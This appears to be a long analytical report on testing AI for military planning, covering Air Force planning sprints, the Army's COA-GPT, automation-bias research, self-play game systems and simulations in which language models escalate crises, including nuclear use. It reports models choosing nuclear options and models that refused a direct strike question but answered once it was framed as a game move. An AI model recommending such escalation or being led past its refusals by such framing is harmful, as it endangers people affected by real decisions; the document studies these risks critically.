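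Selection also affects how much credit a successful forecaster deserves. If ten people make independent forecasts and each has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Newspapers praised Mearsheimer's accuracy after the war. His reasoning makes luck a less likely explanation, but a single success cannot rule it out.

Failed models look easy to repair once the outcome is known. In March 1991, already knowing the result, Dupuy reran his model with revised assumptions and got 70 killed and 417 wounded for the ground war. The Dupuy Institute says it cannot assess the new calculation because he did not publish the details. A forecast can also be right for the wrong reasons. Dupuy's prediction that the war would last 42 days was almost exactly right, but neither he nor anyone else foresaw 38 days of bombing followed by four days of ground combat.

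The most informative historical evidence comes from comparisons within a single war. Between August and December 1942, the U.S. Navy's analysts compared days when threatened convoys had air cover with days when they did not. Submarines torpedoed 0.60 ships a day with air cover and 1.75 without it. The convoys were the same and the submarine packs were about the same size, so the analysts were confident that the aircraft had reduced the losses. Some doubt remains because aircraft could not reach every part of the ocean, and the uncovered days may have been more dangerous for other reasons.

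No such comparison exists for the Gulf War as a whole, so researchers have to use models to ask what might have happened. In a 1996 article, Biddle drew on simulations of 73 Easting, a tank battle in which American troops destroyed a much larger Iraqi force. When the simulated Iraqis avoided some of the mistakes the real ones had made, American losses rose sharply. This supports his view that skill and technology worked together, but only as far as the simulation is reliable.

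Armies can leave better evidence for later researchers by recording each forecast before the event, along with its inputs and the plan it assumes. Analysts could later trace part of Dupuy's error to his troop numbers because he had published them before the war.

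## Trials of AI in planning staffs

An army can test planning software by giving the software and human planners the same problem and comparing their plans. The U.S. Air Force has run the best-known trials of this kind since 2025. In one, the best software was much faster than the human planners and made far fewer mistakes. How far this result applies to war depends on how the Air Force set up the trial and what it counted as a mistake.

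### The Air Force sprint in Las Vegas

In September 2025 the Air Force held DASH 3, the third of its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming. In these two-week experiments, developers build planning tools alongside the people who would use them. Six companies and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators in downtown Las Vegas, at an unclassified branch of a Nellis Air Force Base test center.

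The operators and the tools had to produce courses of action for a range of problems. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) mentions planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a drifting Navy ship. These plans were smaller than an Army staff's. A course of action in DASH 3 might be a bomber's route with the refueling, reconnaissance and cyber support it needs, while a brigade's plan for a river crossing covers several thousand soldiers for a day or more.

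Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the tools generated plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid." People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, also said the machines were up to 90% faster. A 90% cut from 19 minutes leaves almost two minutes, not under one, so the published times can't all come from the same measurement.

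Henley does not report how many problems or planners the trial included, or how many plans each side produced. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense, and neither account mentions whether the evaluators knew which plans came from a machine. If the 97% is a simple share of plans, it must come from at least 29 plans, since one failure in 28 would round to 96%. With one failure in 29, the tool's true rate could be as low as about 82%, at the 95% confidence level. This assumes that the plans fail independently, but a tool that misreads the fuel data for one problem may get every plan for that problem wrong. The number of problems therefore matters more than the number of plans.

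The Air Force also compared the best of several tools with people in general. If all seven tools were equally good, with 80% of their plans viable, and each produced 30 plans, the best score would average about 89% by luck alone. Luck of this size would not explain the gap between the winning tool's 97% and the human score of 48%, but it makes 97% a poor estimate of the tool's future performance. The Air Force has not published the other six tools' scores, which would help improve that estimate.

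### What the vendor and the planners brought to the test

People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The company behind the best tool had "normalized all the data," Ohlund told Breaking Defense, meaning it had put the figures into a consistent format. It had also adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts into a form the software could use. Deciding what written guidance means for a plan is part of mission analysis, so people had done some of the planning before timing began.

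How much this preparation matters depends on how often a staff can reuse it. If the preparation takes four hours and the software then saves 18 minutes on every problem, the staff has saved time overall after 14 problems. A headquarters that plans hundreds of similar missions from the same weapons data would gain a lot, while a brigade that plans one river crossing, with data that change overnight, might lose time.

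The human planners worked under several handicaps. The organizers deliberately put them under stress, gave them an hour, and chose problems outside their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, and one had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The planners also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and performance data they knew. According to Ohlund, people, unlike the computer, forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing.

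Staffs in war also face unfamiliar problems and too much to read, so these conditions were reasonable, but they limit the comparison to one situation. The 48% figure applies to people who had just received 20 pages of new material, and an experienced crew with its own data would probably do better. Ohlund himself said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### What "viable" measures

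The Air Force calls a plan viable if it could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces, according to a War on the Rocks article on smaller headquarters. Ohlund says the tools in DASH 3 took account of risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. Most of these can be calculated.

A plan can pass all these checks and still lose. A northern crossing with enough rafts and fuel is viable wherever the enemy has placed his reserve, but its chance of success depends heavily on the reserve's position. The published DASH 3 results do not include a score for how the plans fared against an enemy who reacted to them.

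Viability still matters, because a plan that runs out of fuel fails against any enemy. The chance that a plan succeeds is the chance that it is viable multiplied by the chance that a viable plan beats the enemy. Since 97% of the machine's plans were viable and 48% of the people's were, the people's viable plans would have to beat the enemy about twice as often as the machine's to succeed as often overall, and nobody has measured whether they would.

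The share of plans that are viable also differs from the chance that a staff ends up with a usable one. If planners write three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or 86%. The staff then has to recognize a viable one, which an Army staff does in its war game. A trial that stops when the plans are written therefore makes human planning look worse than it is in a headquarters with time to check its work.

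Viability also depends on the data that planners and evaluators share. The briefing included each weapon's probability of defeating its target. Gallitelli cites the naval writer Wayne Hughes, who found that people consistently overestimate how effective weapons will be before they are used in war. If a missile's chance of a hit is 0.5 rather than the 0.7 in the spreadsheet, two missiles have a 75% chance of at least one hit, not 91%. The software, the human planners and the evaluators would all be using the wrong figure, so the viability scores would not change.

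### Unusable plans in the earlier sprint

A few months before, in DASH 2, the Air Force had tested a narrower task, choosing a weapon system to destroy an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave reporters the results in September 2025. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software produced 10 courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. But Claude said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable."

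The faults were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An officer who didn't know how the sensor worked could read the plan several times without noticing the mistake. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left developers no time to build in enough checks, and expected later versions to include factors such as cloud.

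The official release, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more positive, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance." Both statements can be true, because people under time pressure also write plans that would not work. The release adds that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The developers already knew the faults when they calculated this, so the figure shows that they could explain the old mistakes. They would need to test the adjusted software on new problems to find out how many mistakes remained.

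The DASH 3 simulation could not fully represent weather, so human controllers announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that weather was not a primary focus. DASH 3 therefore does not show that developers solved the problem with cloud. The rise in viability between the two sprints may partly reflect the different task and test conditions.

Software can produce more plans than an officer has time to check. In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 for each problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of those 300 would be faulty, and checking all 300 at one minute each would take an officer five hours. In practice the software would rank the solutions and the officer would look at the top few, which helps only if the ranking accounts for the factors that matter to the officer. Software that ignores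 cloud when writing plans will probably also ignore it when ranking them.

### How a course-of-action generator works

The Air Force has not described how the winning tool works, but the U.S. Army's COA-GPT is better documented. Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the Army Research Laboratory introduced it in 2024, using a version of the language model GPT-4 that newer models have long surpassed. The general method is still in use and has five steps.

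1. The software turns the situation into text that the model can read. This includes the mission, the terrain, and a list of friendly and enemy units with their types and positions. A second version could also read a map image.
2. It adds instructions about the model's role, relevant military guidance, and the commands that units can carry out, such as moving to a point or attacking a particular unit.
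3. The model writes one or more courses of action in a fixed format. Each has a name, a purpose and a task for every unit, so that another program can read it.
4. The commander comments in ordinary language, for example by asking for a second unit at the northern bridge, and the model revises the plan.
5. A simulation carries out the plan and counts the results.

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the computer game *StarCraft II*. The mission resembled the brigade's problem, since friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with systems that had learned the scenario by trial and error over many simulated battles, and judged its plans at least as sound. COA-GPT needed no such training and could produce or change a plan in seconds.

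The test went further than DASH 3 in one respect, because the plans had to work against an opponent. But that opponent was built into the game and did not study the plan to find its weak point. The game also left out most of what makes a crossing difficult, such as raft repairs, traffic on the approach roads and units that lose contact.

A plan's score in the simulation rose when friendly units made a crossing or destroyed enemy units, and fell when friendly units were lost. If destroying an enemy unit adds as many points as losing a friendly one subtracts, a crossing with equal losses on both sides can score the same as one with no losses, though the difference would matter greatly to a commander with no reserves. Gallitelli warns against relying too much on metrics like these because he fears that moral, human and contextual factors will drop out of planning if nobody can score them.

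Commanders can answer part of this criticism in the fourth step. A commander who cares about a village near the northern bridge can tell the model to avoid it. This works only if the commander thinks of the village and the model applies the instruction throughout the plan. Gallitelli also stresses that it is difficult to forecast an unconventional enemy from his past behavior. Feedback does not solve this problem, but human intelligence officers face it too.

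In 2026, Park and colleagues proposed a more complete architecture for automated planning. COA-GPT starts from a list of enemy units, but a real staff first has to work out where the enemy is. In their design, a language model interprets the higher headquarters' plan while other components build the picture of terrain and enemy from photographs, video, speech and text. The system then forecasts enemy courses of action and develops friendly ones to meet them. It tests these with war-gaming models that differ by level of command, since a battalion's fight needs more detail than a corps's. The commander chooses a course of action, and the system stays in use through execution and a later evaluation of the operation.

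At a river crossing, the staff's map of the enemy may be wrong. Software that carries several possible enemy positions through to the war game could show that a plan works against only one of them. But linking more components together creates more places for an error to enter, and the later components may hide it. A classifier that mistakes decoy bridging trucks for real ones would change the enemy forecast, then the friendly plan, and finally the result of the war game.

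Park and colleagues note that secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about such systems, and that few public tests cover a whole system. Published trials may therefore lag behind what armed forces have tested in private.

### Newer trials and exercises

In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools from its first three sprints in an experiment called MASH. One kind of tool recommends what to do about a target, another ranks weapons or other means for doing it, and a third adds the support the mission needs. If each tool is right 90% of the time and nobody checks between them, all three are right only 73% of the time. In this trial, Air Force and Space Force personnel evaluated the tools and gave their criticism to developers who sat behind them.

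Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. A week later, it could do five or six with the tool. Some of that gain may come from a week of practice. Henley also doesn't say what share of the plans were viable. Host reported in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (2026) that, in July, Ohlund said the analysis was still going on.

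A later Air Force sprint was closer to real planning, with scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed while the operators worked. Software recorded runs with and without the companies' tools. Ohlund wants to move on to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Those will be harder to score, because two experienced officers may grade the same plan differently, whereas evaluators can check a plan's fuel against a table.

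The Army's evidence is less exact but comes from more realistic settings. One brigade used AI during an April 2026 rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where units fight a live opposing force. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Bell, an officer whose unit took part, did not find AI helpful for courses of action, but that it did help with mission analysis and orders. The brigade could send out a warning order, which lets subordinate units start preparing, less than half an hour after orders arrived from division. This gave the staff more time for war gaming.

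Bell and the Air Force tried AI on very different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. DASH 3 gave the software small problems and clean data. A brigade's course of action has to account for thousands of soldiers, terrain that staff officers have only partly seen, and an enemy who is trying to mislead them. Summarizing a division's order and drafting one for the battalions mostly involve working with text, which language models do well and officers can check against the original. One brigade's opinion is weak evidence about AI in general, since a different tool or a more practiced staff might have done better, but it does show that success in a sprint like DASH 3 does not guarantee success in the field.

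In July 2026, the Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California. Leaders at several headquarters could sketch on a shared map to show the software what they wanted. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the system as a research testbed that could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but gives no measured results. Researchers still want to know how such tools change the work of a planning staff and which skills planners will need.

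Students at the U.S. Army's staff college have also used AI agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own, in a planning exercise. One student said in the Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* that the class got real value from AI despite having little experience with it. The students who ran the experiment also wrote the article about its results, so an independent count of errors would be useful.

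In October 2026 the Army reported that its III Armored Corps had tested new AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) mentions the test but does not give its method or results. A corps directs several divisions, so a careful account of this exercise would help show whether AI is useful above brigade level.

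The same article describes a hazard for all such exercises. An AI assistant might summarize a fictional missile strike, another might put the summary in a briefing, and a third might use the briefing to propose a response. If the label marking the strike as part of an exercise is lost, an officer sees three reports that agree because they all come from one invented event. The Army has not reported this happening in the III Armored Corps exercise. Eurasia Review suggests that exercise directors test whether it could happen by deliberately removing a label.

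### How people use machine advice

Air Force leaders say a human will check the software's plans and make the decision, but this protects a force only if the human notices bad plans. Operators in DASH 3 grew more confident in the tools as they used them, and one, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the plans "80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. Greater confidence is an improvement if operators trust good plans more than bad ones, but the published results don't show whether they did.

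In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported one of the largest experiments on this question. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer and could change it after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

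People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, people's self-confidence and how the adviser was described also made a difference.

This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make some headquarters officers too trusting. The experiment cannot establish that, because Horowitz and Kahn measured how much people already knew about AI rather than assigning some of them to a course, and more knowledgeable people may differ in other ways, such as education. The participants were also members of the public judging single aircraft. An officer reviewing a crossing plan has more expertise and more time, but there are many more places in a plan where a mistake could go unnoticed.

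Experiments in aviation come closer to planning. Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute a flight around bad weather using different versions of a planning tool. Pilots who were shown a poor route by the computer early on were more likely to choose it than pilots who had to explore routes themselves. The suggestion affected which alternatives pilots looked at and how they judged them. A staff that asks software for three courses of action before sketching its own could be influenced in the same way.

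Reliable software can make people less watchful. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. Students without the aid did better on those monitoring tasks. Trained planners may behave differently, but these students made the errors despite having learned to use the instruments.

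Suppose an officer in the sprints accepts every good plan and catches half of the faulty ones. If 70% of the tool's plans are valid, about 18% of the plans she accepts are faulty. If 97% are valid, that share falls to 1.5%, even though she checks no better than before. But with so few faulty plans to find, she may stop looking for them, and then 3% of the plans she accepts are faulty. That rate may be acceptable for a supply run but far too high for a river crossing that the brigade cannot repeat.

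Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on the sprints, expects teams of people and machines to outperform either alone, according to the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools*. Experiments in other fields give mixed support. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined results from 106 experiments in 2024 and found that, on average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. This tended to happen when people had to choose among options, and combinations did better when people had to create something. Combinations also tended to outperform both people and AI working alone when the people were better than the AI, probably because such people could tell when to overrule it.

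If this pattern holds for planners, AI may help a team more by drafting courses of action than by choosing one. The Air Force could test Frost's claim by giving the same problems to people alone, software alone and the two together. It could also plant faults in otherwise sound plans, such as using an infrared weapon in cloudy weather, and count how many the officers catch. Asking half the officers to sketch their own plan before they see the software's would show whether doing so helps.

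### Which planning steps the trials cover

The trials have concentrated on writing courses of action. The Air Force treats this as one of 13 steps toward a plan that units can execute, according to Breaking Defense. The Army divides the work differently, into seven steps, and there is even less evidence about AI's use in most of them.

| Planning step | What the trials offer | What they have not measured |
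|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission and mission analysis | One brigade's report that AI helped | How many implied tasks the software misses |
| Developing courses of action | Viability in DASH 3; scores in a computer game for COA-GPT | Success against an enemy who adapts to the plan |
| War-gaming | One brigade's report of more time for it | Whether software finds the enemy's best reply |
| Comparing courses of action | Nothing specific | Whether rankings match the commander's priorities |
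| Approval | Nothing specific | How often commanders approve faulty plans |
| Orders production | One brigade's report of faster orders | Errors and omissions in the orders |

The Army could fill some of these gaps at little extra cost, because its training centers already have an opposing force that fights each visiting brigade. Staffs there could record the software's proposals, the changes officers made and what went wrong. But brigades differ in skill and each one fights only a few battles in a rotation, so it would take years to separate the software's effect from other factors. Simulations can test the same plan hundreds of times, but the results are useful only if the simulated opponents behave enough like real ones.

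## Learned systems in war games and simulated crises

The Air Force sprints provided little evidence about planning tasks that need judgment, such as inferring an opponent's intentions or deciding how much risk to accept for a goal. Games and simulated crises provide some evidence about these tasks. Developers have trained systems to win games in which players hide their forces, bluff, and make and break deals. Other researchers have asked language models what a government should do in an invented crisis, where there is no score to determine which answer is right.

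### Self-play in StarCraft, Stratego and Diplomacy

In self-play, a learned system improves by playing against copies of itself. After each batch of games, the training procedure makes moves that led to wins more likely and moves that led to losses less likely. The copies improve at the same rate, so the system always has an opponent at its own level.

Two learners trained against each other may never settle on a strategy, as the brigade's choice between a northern and a southern crossing shows. Suppose one learner plays the brigade, the other plays the enemy, and each picks the best reply to the other's last move. The brigade goes south, so the enemy puts his reserve there. The brigade switches to the north, the reserve follows, the brigade returns to the south, and the cycle repeats forever. If each learner instead replies to the average of all the other's past moves, the brigade's share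 of northern crossings approaches 3/8, the mix that works equally well wherever the reserve is. The mathematician Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this method converges in any two-player game with a finite list of options in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

In the full version of *StarCraft II*, the game used to test COA-GPT, players build armies in real time and see only the ground near their own units. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind reported in 2019 that their system, AlphaStar, ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. They first trained it to imitate people, then had many versions play each other in a league. The league kept old versions as opponents, which helps prevent agents from circling through the same strategies, and included agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones.

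In the board game Stratego, each player has 40 pieces and cannot see the ranks of the opponent's pieces. Julien Perolat and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained a system called DeepNash on 5.5 billion games against itself, without human examples. In 2022 they reported that it had won 42 of 50 games against expert players online. It had learned to bluff, for example by chasing a strong piece with a weak one.

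Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, is harder to learn through self-play. Everyone can see the pieces, but the players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Because players can gain by cooperating, a system that trains only with copies of itself may learn habits that human partners do not share. Meta's developers therefore kept the strategy of their system, Cicero, close to the way people play. In 40 online games in 2022, it scored more than twice the human average. Cicero used a language model to negotiate, but its core planning came from a separate algorithm trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), as Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues point out in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024).

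### What self-play needs and war lacks

Self-play requires fixed rules, a score and an enormous number of repetitions. A river crossing only partly meets these requirements, and a war barely meets them.

| Requirement | Stratego | A brigade's river crossing | A war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Printed in the box | Known for rafts and roads, unknown for much of what the enemy can do | Either side can bring in new weapons, tactics or allies |
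| A score | Capture the flag | Partly set by the mission, but speed and safety conflict | Governments dispute their aims and revise them |
| Repetitions | Billions | A few exercises, or many simulated runs | None |

A brigade would have to cross a river every day for about 15 million years to practice as many times as DeepNash did. A simulation can provide that much practice, but its programmers have to write the rules, including a list of the actions the enemy can take.

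The games show that software can cope with an opponent who hides, bluffs and adapts. They don't show that it can cope with a real enemy who does something nobody put in the model, such as opening a dam, because a Stratego player can make only the moves the game allows. The games also don't help with choosing an aim, because the rules define what counts as winning.

A staff could still use a system trained by self-play to control the enemy side in its war game. The system might find a reply to the crossing plan that the intelligence officer had missed. Officers should treat its moves as possible enemy actions, not as a forecast, since a real commander may be less skilled than the system or want something else.

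Language models have not practised a given war game billions of times, and they play worse as a result. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) reports how an agent built on a language model performed against demonstration programs on a war-gaming platform. The agent won about 41% of its games over 16 scenarios. It won only 19% against the program that played the red side, and in six scenarios it never beat that program. Later models may do better.

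### Escalation among eight invented countries

Language models can answer questions that have no score, so researchers have used them to study crises between states. Rivera and colleagues had models govern eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, with a single model playing all eight in each game. Every day each country chose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations (neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack) and ran each combination 10 times, for a total of 150 games.

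They sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level x a score of

2ˣ − 4,

so that a step toward peace counts −2, a violent attack 28 and a nuclear attack 60. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree as the game went on. Scores were generally higher at the end than at the beginning, but most of these increases could have been chance. GPT-3.5 changed most, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral situation. In that situation, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons in about 0.2% of their actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them in any situation. A version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm did so in 7% of its actions.

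The average scores are less informative than the shares of violent actions. In the neutral situation, GPT-4 scored 9.78 with no violent actions, while Llama-2-Chat scored 4.44 although about 2.8% of its actions were violent or nuclear. GPT-4 scored higher because it did more each day, and every military gesture added points.

The countries' descriptions also gave some of them conflicting goals, even in the neutral situation. Rivera and colleagues say that they did not sufficiently study games without such conflicts, and that other instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive. Their experiment therefore shows that these models could escalate suddenly and without an obvious pattern, but not how often a model advising a real ministry would do so.

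All five models are now obsolete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 later models, including o1 and o3-mini. The finding therefore held across one change of generation, but newer systems have since replaced those models too, and conclusions about current models require evidence from those systems.

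### Models and national-security experts

Only one of these studies compares models with experts who faced the same crisis. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academia and put them in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a standoff with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They first set rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after the weapon misfired and killed Chinese sailors. They had 21 possible actions across the two rounds.

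The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of this kind, running 80 games for each version of the instructions. For 16 of the 21 actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose the action. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But with 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a difference of less than about 18 percentage points would not be significant for an action that half the teams choose, so some of the apparent agreement may come from the small number of teams.

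All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also preferred to let the new weapon pick targets automatically. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when it was given the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. It may have given so much weight to protecting lives that it neglected avoiding escalation.

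In the simulated discussions, team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions demanded a debate. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices. This is a serious defect in a tool for predicting how particular people will act, including an enemy commander whose temperament the staff knows. It matters less for advice, because Lamparth and colleagues asked the models to imitate human teams rather than to give their own recommendations.

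### Free-form advice

A staff officer would usually ask a model an open question rather than give it a list of 21 actions. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) used much the same Taiwan scenario but asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to recommend a course of action in their own words. They ran 20 simulations per model and collected 20 answers to an identical prompt in each simulation.

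To compare the answers, they used a program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. If B(aᵢ, aⱼ) is the similarity of two answers, the inconsistency of a set of 20 is the average of

1 − B(aᵢ, aⱼ)

over all 190 pairs. In a separate check, replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. The researchers treated anything from 0.25 upward as a sign of some real difference, and all five models exceeded that level.

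The score doesn't show whether two answers contradict each other. One pair from GPT-4 scored 0.73, about as high as any set in the experiment. Both answers recommended talks through the United Nations and better protection for the fleet. The first also recommended withdrawing a damaged ship, while the second recommended spending $200 million on automated defenses and allowing crews to use flares and sound cannons. A president could do most of what both recommended, but they differ on what the navy should do next, and an officer who asked only once would see only one of them.

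Some of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Lowering it from the usual 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the inconsistency, but the answers still differed more than rewordings of a single answer would. When the researchers removed the randomness entirely and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, most models' answers varied about as much as they had at a temperature of 0.2. A headquarters can therefore get the same answer to the same prompt by setting the temperature to zero, but two officers who phrase a question differently may still get different advice.

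### Nuclear crises with newer models

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used more recent models for *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. With a small probability, an accident made a chosen action more severe, and only the side responsible was told that it was an accident.

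At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The table counts each side of a game separately, so every model appears 14 times.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both times through an accident |

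GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four games against other models, but with a deadline it won six of eight. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. If the games were independent, chance would produce a difference in nuclear use this large only about three times in a thousand. But the games with deadlines also had different plots, such as a regime fighting for survival, so the deadline may not be the whole cause.

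In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did, and Gemini predicted from this pattern that it would mount an all-out conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign instead. Its past behavior had been a good guide only while it still had time to recover, and a human intelligence officer could easily have made the same mistake.

No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions. Payne finds this alarming, but the game's rules partly explain it. Each turn, the side that had escalated further generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but no rule deducted points for civilian deaths. A model that learned from earlier turns would have found that escalating helped it win.

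Later in 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues) replaced the long game with single questions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country had to decide and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force.

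The models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23% of these answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose use less than 2% of the time. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of these prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The 43% is less bad than it sounds, because a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time on every prompt would give it five times in a row on only 44% of prompts. But such a model would give the same answer at least four times out of five on 84% of prompts, and the actual figure was 67%. The models were therefore quite stable on some scenarios and very unstable on others, and a staff cannot tell from the average which kind of question it is asking.

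### From simulated behavior to real advice

GPT-5.2 took part in both 2026 studies and behaved very differently in them. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games but in less than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because a game contains many decisions. A 2% chance per turn over 16 turns, about the average length of a game, adds up to

1 − 0.98¹⁶ = 28%.

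The rest must come from the setting, such as the rules that rewarded escalation, the deadlines or the rival's own attacks. Predicting what GPT-5.2 would recommend to a real government requires knowing which of the two settings the real one resembles, and neither study can show which.

Even within the benchmark, a model's tendencies on one kind of question did not carry over to another. Claude's answers were among the least forceful in a crisis, but they rejected cooperation on arms control more often than those of five of the other seven models. A model's answers about crises are therefore probably a poor guide to its answers about planning tasks such as a river crossing.

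Small changes in a prompt can also matter. Adding sentences about an existential threat and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) covers eight models, including some of the newest in this literature, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a game about sovereignty over Greenland. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt primed them for coercion, so sensitivity to framing has not disappeared as models have improved. Some sensitivity is desirable, since an adviser who ignored a threat to the country's survival would be useless, but it is difficult to separate a reaction to new facts from a reaction to tone.

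Language is a clearer case, because translation should not change the facts. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), researchers scripted the first nine rounds of an escalating conflict and let nine models decide only the tenth, varying only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Allied headquarters that work in different languages could get different advice from the same software.

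The stakes in that experiment were also artificial. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered once the question was a move in an academic game. Such a simulation leaves out the refusals that a real adviser might meet. Rivera and colleagues instead told their models that the actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation, but nobody knows whether this affected the models' answers. Human players of war games know that nobody will die, so the lack of real stakes also weakens comparisons with people.

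These crises also have no agreed right answer, which is an equally serious problem. Lamparth and colleagues designed theirs so that no choice was best, and Jensen and colleagues deliberately supplied no answer key. A high rate of nuclear threats is therefore not necessarily a high rate of mistakes. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. The difference could reflect a prejudice picked up in training, or knowledge of doctrine, since some states openly threaten early nuclear use. The benchmark's questions cannot show whether a model is predicting what North Korea would probably do, which may be useful to an intelligence officer, or recommending it.

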